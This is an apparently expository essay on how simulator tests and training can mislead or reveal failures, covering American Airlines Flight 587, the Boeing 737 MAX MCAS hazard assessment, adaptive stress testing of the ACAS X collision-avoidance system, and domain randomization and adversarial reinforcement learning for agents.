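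The largest gap in the evidence is how long the advantage of varied practice lasts. The pilots in the 2018 experiment took the test soon after practicing, and they had not trained to full proficiency. EBT sessions are six months apart, and a real engine failure may come years after the last relevant exercise. Pilots trained on predictable scenarios might catch up with more practice, or the advantage of varied practice might grow as pilots forget the details and remember the principle. Gillen, a researcher who tested startle training with crews from a major US airline, called for studies over longer intervals, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. For airlines, the most useful study would bring the pilots back for their next regular session and give them a new emergency before any refresher.

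## When a simulated failure misleads: American Airlines 587 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The experiments on surprise relied on simulators that behaved roughly like the aircraft. If a simulation is inaccurate, practice may leave pilots worse prepared than no practice, and a test may make a dangerous design look safe. American Airlines trained its pilots with a simulator exercise that secretly disabled the controls for a few seconds. In 2001 one of those pilots broke the tail fin off an Airbus A300 by working the rudder pedals. Boeing tested how pilots would react to a fault in the 737 MAX, but left out the alarms that accompanied the fault on two flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

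### An upset that pilots could not prevent

American Airlines began developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996. A review of airliner accidents over the previous ten years had found that loss of control was the leading cause, and airline pilots generally had no training in recovering from upsets. The course combined classroom teaching with simulator exercises. One exercise began with a takeoff behind a heavy jet, and the instructor warned the crew about wake turbulence, the swirling air that another aircraft's wings leave behind.

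The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the investigators' report on the A300 crash, describes the simulator exercise. When the instructor pressed a button, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees (wings vertical) the other way. So that a pilot who reacted promptly could not stop the roll early, the simulator suppressed the effect of the rudder, the ailerons and the spoilers (panels on the wings that help the ailerons) until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. The controls then took another 1.3 seconds to regain their full effect. By then the aircraft was rolling so fast that it usually went past 90 degrees anyway.

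The pilots didn't know that their simulator controls had no effect. Instructors told them to react quickly, and at least two instructors who had trained the first officer of Flight 587 taught pilots to use some rudder.

The exercise had a sensible purpose, because pilots can't practice recovering from a 90-degree bank unless the simulator puts them in one. But the scenario falsely attributed the roll to a heavy jet's wake. In pilots' reports to a NASA safety database, wakes usually rolled large airliners by 30 degrees or less, and never by more than 60. The NTSB knew of no accident in which a wake had made such a heavy aircraft lose control.

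Pilots could also wrongly conclude that the wake was stronger than the controls, because nothing happened at first when they turned the wheel and pushed a pedal. Holding both at their limits worked well in the simulator, because they would then have the most effect as soon as the software allowed. In a real A300 the controls would have worked from the start. The simulator also could not reproduce the sideways forces that follow a hard push on the rudder, so pilots didn't feel how violent such a push would be.

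In December 2002, investigators had six pilots fly the exercise several times. In four of the runs, the investigators set the method, ranging from a partly turned wheel with no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every method, so pilots couldn't learn from this exercise how powerful the rudder was. But in the last run, the pilots chose their own method, and most used nearly full wheel and only part of the rudder, so the exercise did not inevitably lead pilots to push a pedal to its stop.

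### How Flight 587 lost its fin

On November 12, 2001, Flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York for Santo Domingo 1 minute and 40 seconds after a Japan Air Lines 747. The first officer was flying, and had asked whether the captain was happy with the distance between the two aircraft. The A300 met the 747's wake twice, the second time while already banked 23 degrees to the left in a turn. The NTSB calculated that the second encounter would have rolled the plane about 10 degrees further if nobody had touched the controls, and that a modest turn of the control wheel would have corrected this.

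The first officer turned the wheel most of the way to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal to its limit. He then alternately pushed the left and right pedals to their limits. The fin broke off 6.5 seconds after the first push. The crash killed all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

The rudder is a poor tool for rolling an airliner. It swings the nose to one side, so the aircraft moves slightly sideways through the air (sideslip), and the sideslip then rolls the aircraft. This takes time, and the roll can continue after the pilot has reversed the rudder because it depends mainly on the sideslip. A pilot who pushes the other pedal to stop a roll may have caused that roll with an earlier push.

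Each rudder reversal on Flight 587 came while the aircraft was still swinging from the one before. The sideslip grew from about 4 degrees to 7 and then to 11 or 12 in about five seconds. The resulting load on the fin was about twice the design limit, and the rules required the fin to withstand only one and a half times that limit. Those rules assumed one full push on a pedal, not a series of reversals. An American Airlines manager told investigators that most of the airline's pilots believed even repeated reversals couldn't damage the aircraft below a certain speed, and Flight 587 was flying below that speed.

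If the first officer had stopped making control inputs at any time before the fin broke, the aircraft would have straightened out by itself. The NTSB thought he probably blamed the wake for motion that he was causing. In the simulator training, which he had been through four times, the A300 rolled a little one way and then violently the other. Over New York, the wake rolled the real aircraft slightly left and his inputs rolled it hard to the right, which he may have mistaken for the large roll he had practiced.

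### Training or the rudder

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Flight 587 crash was the first officer overloading the fin with "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs." It named the design of the rudder system and elements of American's training program as contributing factors.

The A300-600's rudder pedals moved more than three and a half inches in a check on the ground. At 240 knots, a light push was enough to move them to a stop at about 30 percent of that distance. The plane had the lightest pedal forces of the airliners that investigators compared, and it was twice as responsive to a given pedal movement at 250 knots as at 165. Airlines had not taught pilots about this, so the first officer may have thought he was using a third of the rudder when he was using all of it. American's simulator was also misleading about pedal movement because its software made the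 rudder cables too stretchy. Pilots who pushed hard at 240 knots could move the pedals 10 to 19 degrees, when the real limit was about 8.

*American Airlines, Airbus Position for Flight 587 Final Hearing* (Dornheim and Fiorino, 2004) reports that Airbus accused American of encouraging pilots to roll the aircraft with the rudder and reinforcing this with negative training. Airbus also complained that American had suppressed the simulator's controls without clearing the change with Airbus or the FAA. American replied that the sensitive rudder had drawn the pilot into the reversals, citing a study that Ronald Hess, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, had done for the NTSB. AVweb's *Focus Still On Rudder Control* reports that three pilots in a ground test, including one from Airbus, could not adjust their pedal pushes to get half the rudder's travel.

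American also accused Airbus of keeping quiet about earlier flights on which rudder movements had overloaded the fins of A300s and A310s, including an American flight in May 1997. The airline insisted that its instructors would not have taught such violent inputs. But its pilots' union said the crew had flown as trained, Sobie reports.

American had received warnings about its course. In May 1997 one of its managers wrote that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach pilots to use the rudder as their main means of roll control in some recoveries, and that the simulators would probably give pilots false confidence. That August, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA called the program excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. American denied that it taught pilots to use the rudder first, and added a segment on the rudder's power to a training video. These letters dealt with technique and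 the general limits of simulators. An outside reviewer would have had more trouble noticing that the simulator suppressed the controls, since even the pilots flying it did not know.

The NTSB's staff had listed the training before the rudder design. At the final meeting, the board reversed the order, and two of its five members objected. One of them, Carol Carmody, pointed out that the staff had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before he took American's course. She also wrote that the rudder system had caused no trouble in 16 million hours of testing and flying, but American's list of overloaded fins contradicts this. The order may have had little to do with the evidence. In FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*, the board's chairman complains that the parties lobbied the board more than in any other investigation.

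The best evidence against the training comes from a flight in 1997, when the same first officer flew a Boeing 727 into a wake and rapidly pushed the rudder pedals all the way, alternating between them. When the captain questioned this, he insisted that the program had taught him to do it. But he had taken the classroom course that March and did not start the simulator training until November, so he may have learned the habit in the classroom or misunderstood what he heard there. The captain had never seen another pilot react this way, although American was giving the course to all its pilots. The simulator exercise also explains the first push on Flight 587 better than the reversals, because instructors taught pilots to use some rudder but did not teach them to swing it from side to side. The NTSB concluded only that the exercise "could have" misled him.

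After the crash, American stopped presenting the exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet. Instead, the instructor put the simulator into a steep bank, froze it to discuss the situation, and then handed over control for the recovery. The NTSB found similar weaknesses in other airlines' courses and asked the FAA for guidance on avoiding negative training. It suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a computer screen, might sometimes be better for teaching pilots about upsets, because it would be less likely to give them false information. AVweb's *FAA NPRM* reports that the FAA later proposed modifying about 215 A300s and A310s, for example by adding a device to limit pedal travel.

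### The hazard test for MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tend to push the nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of two sensors measured too steep an angle, MCAS could move the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only when the pilots flew by hand with the flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

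Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, so its engineers put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would. A wheel beside the pilots turned with the stabilizer, the control column became heavier, and the nose dropped. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says Boeing did not simulate the failures that could trigger MCAS because it wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever the cause.

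One of those failures, a false sensor reading, also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The false reading triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments were showing different speeds and altitudes. The pilots in Boeing's test experienced none of this.

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize the unwanted movement, hold the nose up with the column, and immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the load. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer and carry out a memorized procedure, which included moving two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

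On this basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major," which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." The rating helps determine how much protection the design needs and what pilots have to learn, so a misleading simulator test can affect both. In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall at low speed. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

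### What the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced

On October 29, 2018, the captain's stick shaker started as Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta. The sensor on his side read about 20 degrees higher than the other one, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked a controller for their altitude and later their speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. Later, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter its last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

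A different crew had landed safely with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several MCAS inputs, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They found the right procedure, but not immediately, and they also worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes.

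Soon after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognize the fault and to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on March 10, 2019, the reading from the captain's sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 59 degrees above the other sensor's shortly after takeoff. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows two brief trim movements by the pilots about half a minute before impact, so the motor was probably on again. Five seconds after those movements, MCAS acted again and the nose dropped. All 157 people aboard died.

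The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not analyze the pilots' actions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Multiple alerts divide pilots' attention, and each may point to a different checklist. Surprise may delay their response further, as it seemed to in the stall experiment. The Ethiopian flight shows that a crew that uses the right switches late may still have to fly a badly trimmed aircraft.

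A test with all the alerts might well have exposed the problem. If, for example, one crew in three would fail to respond in time, the chance that ten crews would all succeed is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent. But the test would work only with ordinary airline crews who did not know what was coming, because pilots who know they are there to assess a runaway stabilizer already know much of what they would otherwise have to work out.

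### The 2019 recommendations and later changes

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany an unwanted movement of the flight controls, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also called for the same review of other American airliners and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

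It also wanted the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and build them into its certification rules. A joint FAA and industry study had already found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002. The remaining recommendations called for standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once, and a requirement to install such systems.

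The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021) lists the agency's emergency directive after the Lion Air crash and its emergency order grounding the aircraft after the Ethiopian one. The FAA lifted that order in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they showed too steep an angle. The FAA also made simulator training compulsory for MAX pilots. Pilots of earlier 737s could previously qualify for the MAX with a computer course. The new training included a false sensor reading during takeoff and the alerts it caused.

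This training prepares pilots for a fault the industry already knows about, but better checks on designers' assumptions could help with faults nobody has met yet. In December 2020 Congress told the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times. That addresses the assumption that pilots respond immediately, but a response time is realistic only if the pilots in the test see and hear what they would in flight.

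### A harmful response and missing symptoms

American's exercise misrepresented how the aircraft responded to pilots' inputs, so it could teach them a response that was harmful in flight. Boeing's test left out part of the fault. The stabilizer moved as MCAS would have moved it, but the pilots did not have to notice this while the control column shook and the instruments disagreed. The test was not meant to train those pilots, and it misled the engineers and regulators who relied on its results.

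A different check would have caught each error. American could have compared its exercise with records of real wake encounters, and told pilots in the debriefing that the simulator had disabled their controls. Boeing could have injected the fault one step earlier, by falsifying the sensor reading and letting the simulator compute the consequences. If the simulator modeled the connections between the sensor and the other instruments, the alerts would have appeared without anyone scripting them.

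Boeing's decision to ignore the cause was defensible in itself. The cutout switches stop a runaway stabilizer whatever set it off, and before Apollo 11 NASA had successfully trained controllers using only the symptom, a program alarm. But the cause determines what else the crew sees and hears, and therefore how soon they think of the switches.

Choosing faults differently would not have corrected either simulation. American's computer already picked the direction of the first roll arbitrarily, and the controls stopped responding whichever way the aircraft rolled.

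## A learned search for failures in the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

Boeing's engineers chose one fault for their hazard test and assumed that pilots would respond promptly. Engineers can instead have an algorithm search for the events that make a system fail. Researchers from NASA, Stanford and other institutions did this with ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method while the FAA was still developing ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account with more experiments.

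### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart, and a collision-avoidance system is the last safeguard if that fails. It tracks nearby aircraft, mainly through their radio transponders. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. It also sends a message to the other aircraft so that the two don't both climb or both descend.

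Large airliners have carried an older system, TCAS, since the 1990s. TCAS projects each aircraft's path forward in a straight line and applies a long set of rules that people wrote. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X uses a table instead. The table covers combinations of the two aircraft's height difference, their vertical speeds, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. For each combination, it lists a penalty for every possible advisory, and ACAS X issues the one with the lowest penalty.

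To fill in the table, the designers assigned a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an advisory. A computer then worked backward from the moment of collision, calculating which choice at each earlier moment would lead to the lowest total penalty on average. The penalties balance safety against unnecessary alerts, which had become common with TCAS as traffic grew. Because nobody wrote the individual decisions, engineers can't check them by reading a set of rules and have to test the table in simulated encounters.

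### Why random encounters reveal few failures

The usual measure of failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

Engineers normally draw encounters at random from a statistical model of how aircraft fly when they are close together. In one set of almost six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 5,700 with ACAS X and 1 in 4,600 with TCAS. Random simulation measures such rates well but is inefficient for collecting failures to study, because thousands of runs end safely for each one that fails. A run in which the aircraft miss by 600 feet also has no effect on which encounter is tried next. Katz and colleagues point out that if the probability were one in a billion, a reliable estimate would take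 billions of runs. The developers also spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting and retesting ACAS X, so the time taken by slow tests added up.

### The reward for a probable failure

Adaptive stress testing treats the encounter as a sequence of decisions by an adversary. The simulator contains ACAS X and its environment, including the aircraft and their pilots. At each step, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance, the simulator calculates what happens next, and the algorithm receives a reward. In the ACAS X experiments, each step lasted one second, and the disturbances were the pilots' intended changes in speed, climb rate and turn rate.

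The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X, five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. Until they responded, they kept flying as they had intended. The algorithm did not choose these responses, but it could still choose the pilots' turns and changes in speed after they began to climb or descend as instructed.

The reward *R* depends on whether the run has ended:

- if it ends in a near mid-air collision, *R* = *R*ₑ
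- if it ends without one, *R* = −*d*
- at every earlier step, *R* = log *p*(*x* | *s*)

*R*ₑ is a fixed bonus for finding a failure. It is usually zero, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The bonus can be zero because every run that ends without a failure is penalized by *d*, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. A miss by 600 feet therefore gets a smaller penalty than a miss by 3,000, which steers the algorithm toward failures.

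The last term keeps the events plausible. The state *s* is the current situation, *x* is the disturbance, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is how likely that disturbance is in it. For two-aircraft encounters, the likelihoods came from a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar records of American air traffic. The algorithm adds the logarithms of the likelihoods over the run, so an improbable maneuver lowers the total. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. For example, likelihoods of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a product of 0.01, and their natural logarithms add up to −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01.

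One near collision that the search found had a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is about −40, so with a zero bonus its total reward would be about −40. An ordinary run in which the aircraft missed each other by 600 feet would score far lower, because it would lose 600 points for the distance alone, if *d* is in feet. Once the search has found a near collision, it can improve its score only by finding a more probable one. A near collision ten times as likely would score 2.3 points higher.

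(These likelihoods are probability densities, because speeds and turn rates vary continuously. They are useful for ranking similar sequences, but 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is not the chance that such an encounter will happen.)

The Apollo supervisors had argued with Marshall's engineers, who objected to rehearsing improbable failures. Adaptive stress testing addresses the same concern by giving improbable failures lower scores without excluding them. Lee and colleagues needed this penalty because a reckless enough pilot can defeat any collision-avoidance system by swerving at the last moment, and engineers can learn little about the system's design from such failures.

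The distance term is a rougher guide because it measures straight-line distance, while the definition of a near mid-air collision allows five times as much distance horizontally as vertically. Two aircraft at the same height and 510 feet apart are only 10 feet from counting as a failure, but they score worse than two aircraft 150 feet apart vertically, which are 50 feet from it. This could send the search in a less useful direction, though it doesn't affect which runs count as failures.

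### Monte Carlo tree search

The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the researchers could not see its internal state or save a run halfway through. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The algorithm chose a seed for each second of the encounter, and the simulator turned it into maneuvers. To return to an earlier moment, the algorithm restarted the run and reused the seeds up to that point. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that using seeds also avoided the need to control every part of a complicated simulator directly.

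Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm used to choose the seeds, records the choices it has tried as a tree. The start of the encounter is the trunk, each seed for the first second is a branch, and each seed for the next second is a smaller branch off that one. In every run, the algorithm follows branches that have led to high rewards until it reaches a point it has not recorded. It adds that point to the tree, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the total reward to update its estimate for each branch it followed.

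If it always took the branch with the best average, it might settle too early on a mediocre one. It therefore adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried and chooses the highest value of

average reward + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of visits to that point, *n* is the number of times it has tried the branch, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. Lee and colleagues set *c* to 100. Suppose the algorithm has visited a point 100 times. One branch has averaged −200 over 50 tries, and another has averaged −300 over two. The bonuses are about 30 and 152, so the scores are −170 and −148, and the algorithm tries the second branch again. If it keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the algorithm returns to the first.

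There are far too many seeds to try every one, so the algorithm limits the number of branches at each point and raises the limit as visits to that point increase. With the researchers' settings, a point with 100 visits could have about 25 branches. At the end, the algorithm returns the best run it found, and engineers can replay that run's seeds to watch the failure.

### What the search found

The researchers searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each. The starting positions and speeds came from a distribution of realistic encounters likely to lead to a near collision, and stayed fixed during each search. The algorithm found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. The researchers also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each. In these, the aircraft started on a circle and flew toward its center, which they would have reached after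 about 40 seconds. The algorithm found a near mid-air collision in 25 of these encounters.

Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random sampling, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop because tree search does extra work in each run. Tree search found near collisions in more of the 100 encounters as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any time limit. This is strong evidence that guiding the search helped, but they did not compare tree search with other guided methods.

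Many of the failures involved bad timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb when his aircraft was above the other. The two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before he responded, so his climb began below the other aircraft and took him back toward it. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the pilots' delay left too little time for the reversal to work. Neither the delay nor the crossing would have been dangerous by itself. Most of the failures had several causes, as this one did.

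In other encounters, an aircraft made an unusually tight turn, or a pilot maneuvered in the wrong direction before obeying. ACAS X handled most of these wrong-way maneuvers. Sometimes two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated toward the other. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier, but this would have caused more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues thought such maneuvers were even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the model left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots about nearby aircraft before the first advisory.

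The most useful failure involved three aircraft, which ACAS X coordinated in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, so ACAS X gave them all the same vertical speed, and they came together without gaining any vertical separation.

The developers already knew about this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it, so the search had found a real defect without guidance on where to look. The researchers reported all their results to the ACAS X team, and these became part of the case for certification. RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Lee and colleagues don't identify a particular change to the table that resulted from their search. Unlike an agent that trains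 against an adversary, ACAS X did not learn from the failures, so its developers had to decide what to fix.

### ACAS X against TCAS

A new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. To look for such situations, the researchers ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one using ACAS X and the other using TCAS. They changed the reward so that the algorithm gained points when ACAS X failed and lost points when TCAS failed. They then reversed the roles.

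The algorithm searched 2,700 starting encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each encounter, for 27,000 runs per direction. Near collisions occurred in 28 runs when it searched for failures of ACAS X alone, and in 39 when it searched for failures of TCAS alone. The 28 runs came from only 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so the runs were not independent.

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that ACAS X did better than TCAS in these counts, as it had in other studies. The random simulations are better evidence of relative safety, because they sample encounters in proportion to how likely they are under the model. In those simulations, near collisions were 17 to 54 percent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

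The paired search showed why the systems differed. ACAS X waits longer before issuing an advisory, which avoids many unnecessary alerts. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X did not. In another, TCAS failed because it kept issuing instructions just before the aircraft crossed in altitude. By the time the pilots responded, each instruction brought the planes closer together. The aircraft crossed three times before the near collision. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

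### What the search could miss

The algorithm can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In these experiments, the sensors had no errors and the pilots always obeyed the system's advisories after a fixed delay. However long it ran, the algorithm could not have found a collision like the one over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

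Other tests of collision avoidance have the same weakness. Stroeve (2025) argues in *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* that they have considered sensor errors and variation in pilots' performance only to a limited extent. The researchers could add both to the disturbances, but they would need good data on how often pilots respond late or not at all. If the model made disobedience too common, the algorithm would keep returning failures that rarely happen, and if the model made it too rare, the algorithm might return failures caused by strange turns instead of ones caused by disobedience.

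A failure with a high reward can also be unlikely to occur, because the reward counts the likelihood of each maneuver but not the likelihood of the starting position. In one ACAS X failure, the aircraft began in such an odd arrangement that the researchers were unsure how the aircraft could have got there.

The search found no near collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, but that doesn't prove they were safe, because the algorithm may have missed one. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a failure is impossible under stated assumptions. But they are hard to apply to large, complicated systems, so engineers often have to simplify the system first.

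The search also doesn't measure how often a system fails. A near collision in 18 of 100 encounters doesn't mean an 18 percent failure rate, because the algorithm was designed to cause near collisions. The probability of the most likely failure doesn't give the rate either. If that failure has a one in a million chance, but 1,000 others each have half that chance, the total is about 1 in 2,000. The reward also doesn't favor finding different kinds of failure once the algorithm has found a probable one. The researchers got variety mainly by starting from many encounters.

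Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, proposed a separate step that uses the failures the search has found to estimate the failure rate. They sample new runs from a distribution that favors similar failures, then give less weight to the runs it favors more. This can make the estimate much more efficient, but it depends on the new distribution still covering the failures that the search missed.

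### From airliners to drones and spacecraft

Engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to systems harder to inspect than ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* examined a version of ACAS X for small drones, using a neural network instead of tree search to choose the disturbances. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tested a system that had learned to keep aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues report that by 2025 the method had spread to self-driving cars and large language models.

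Adaptive stress testing appeals to spacecraft engineers mainly because they have few chances to test an autonomous system in flight. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for spacecraft that adapt during their missions, recommends using it to find rare and dangerous situations in closed-loop simulations. Such a spacecraft's behavior depends on a long series of observations and decisions, so engineers cannot test every possibility. The roadmap also says that NASA centers, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, are exploring related methods.

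*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of tests for a neural network that controls which way a satellite points. It places adaptive stress testing, which it still calls an emerging approach, in the first stage, when the simulation is simple and each run takes little compute. Engineers then test the network in a more detailed simulation, on the actual flight processor, with real sensors and motors, and finally in orbit.

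This order makes sense because the search needs thousands of runs, but a simple simulation may produce failures that the real spacecraft would not have and miss others that it would. Engineers can check the failures they find by repeating the same disturbances in a more detailed simulation. To find the missed ones, they have to test again at the later stages. Hobbs and colleagues suggest injecting sensor and actuator faults in the tests with real hardware, but they had not yet done so.

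## Random faults and learned adversaries in the training of agents

Unlike ACAS X, which did not learn from the failures that the search found, an agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn from failures if engineers put difficult conditions into its training. How often the agent practices each fault depends on whether a computer draws these conditions at random or an adversary chooses them.

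### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means training an agent in simulations whose conditions vary at random within a range set by the designers. Engineers use it mainly because simulators are inaccurate. Training a robot with many different amounts of friction, rather than just one, may keep it from falling on a real floor. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to researchers who added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors in 1995. Engineers now also vary masses, delays, motor efficiency and gusts of wind.

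The agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. If condition *f* has probability *p*(*f*), and policy π earns an expected return *R*(π, *f*) in it, training looks for the policy with the highest average

*J*(π) = Σ *p*(*f*) × *R*(π, *f*),

where the sum covers every condition in the range.

Domain randomization could also be applied to faults, such as a weakened motor on a small drone. A drone with four propellers becomes unstable as soon as one motor weakens. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) describes a learned controller that held a simulated drone in position despite thrust losses of up to 36 percent. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with a propeller that fails in flight. To train such a controller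 by domain randomization, engineers would have the computer randomly choose which motor weakens, by how much and when.

Designers have to choose carefully when to vary the conditions and by how much. According to Muratore and colleagues, engineers most often draw the conditions once, at the start of an episode. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tied a random change to an event, such as the start of a landing, although flight instructors do this routinely. The variation must be large enough to have an effect but small enough for the agent to learn.

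### Why rare faults count for little

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a fault occurs in one episode out of 1,000. An agent that crashes whenever the fault occurs, but is otherwise perfect, has an average return of 0.999. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at such an agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the situations that expose a mistake make up a share of ε or less, training may accept a policy that makes the mistake every time. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on how the agent learns.

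Designers can make a rare fault more common in training than in service, but they first have to know which fault needs the extra practice.

### Finding rare failures with weaker agents

Random sampling also makes such a weakness hard to notice after training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind studied this with agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated humanoid standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting positions at random would have needed more episodes than training took to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

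Adaptive stress testing could measure progress toward a failure by the distance between two aircraft. The DeepMind researchers recorded only whether the agent failed, so a search on the finished agent would have had almost no information to guide it. The agent had failed much more often early in its training, so the researchers used episodes from that period to train a neural network that predicted the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

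| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Each figure is the median for five agents. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, replaying the starting positions that had caused failures during training, took about 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

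The DeepMind researchers also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent failed, through the kind of weighted sampling that Lipkis and Agogino later proposed for adaptive stress testing. They needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. With guided testing, the researchers could choose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen with random testing.

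The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. If late training introduces a new weakness, the predictor has no examples of it and may direct the tests to other cases. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

### Training against an adversary

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, an adversary disturbs the agent throughout its training. In their version, it applied forces to selected joints of a simulated robot. The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so whatever one gains the other loses. If π is the agent's policy and ν the adversary's, the objective is

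max over π of [ min over ν of *R*(π, ν) ].

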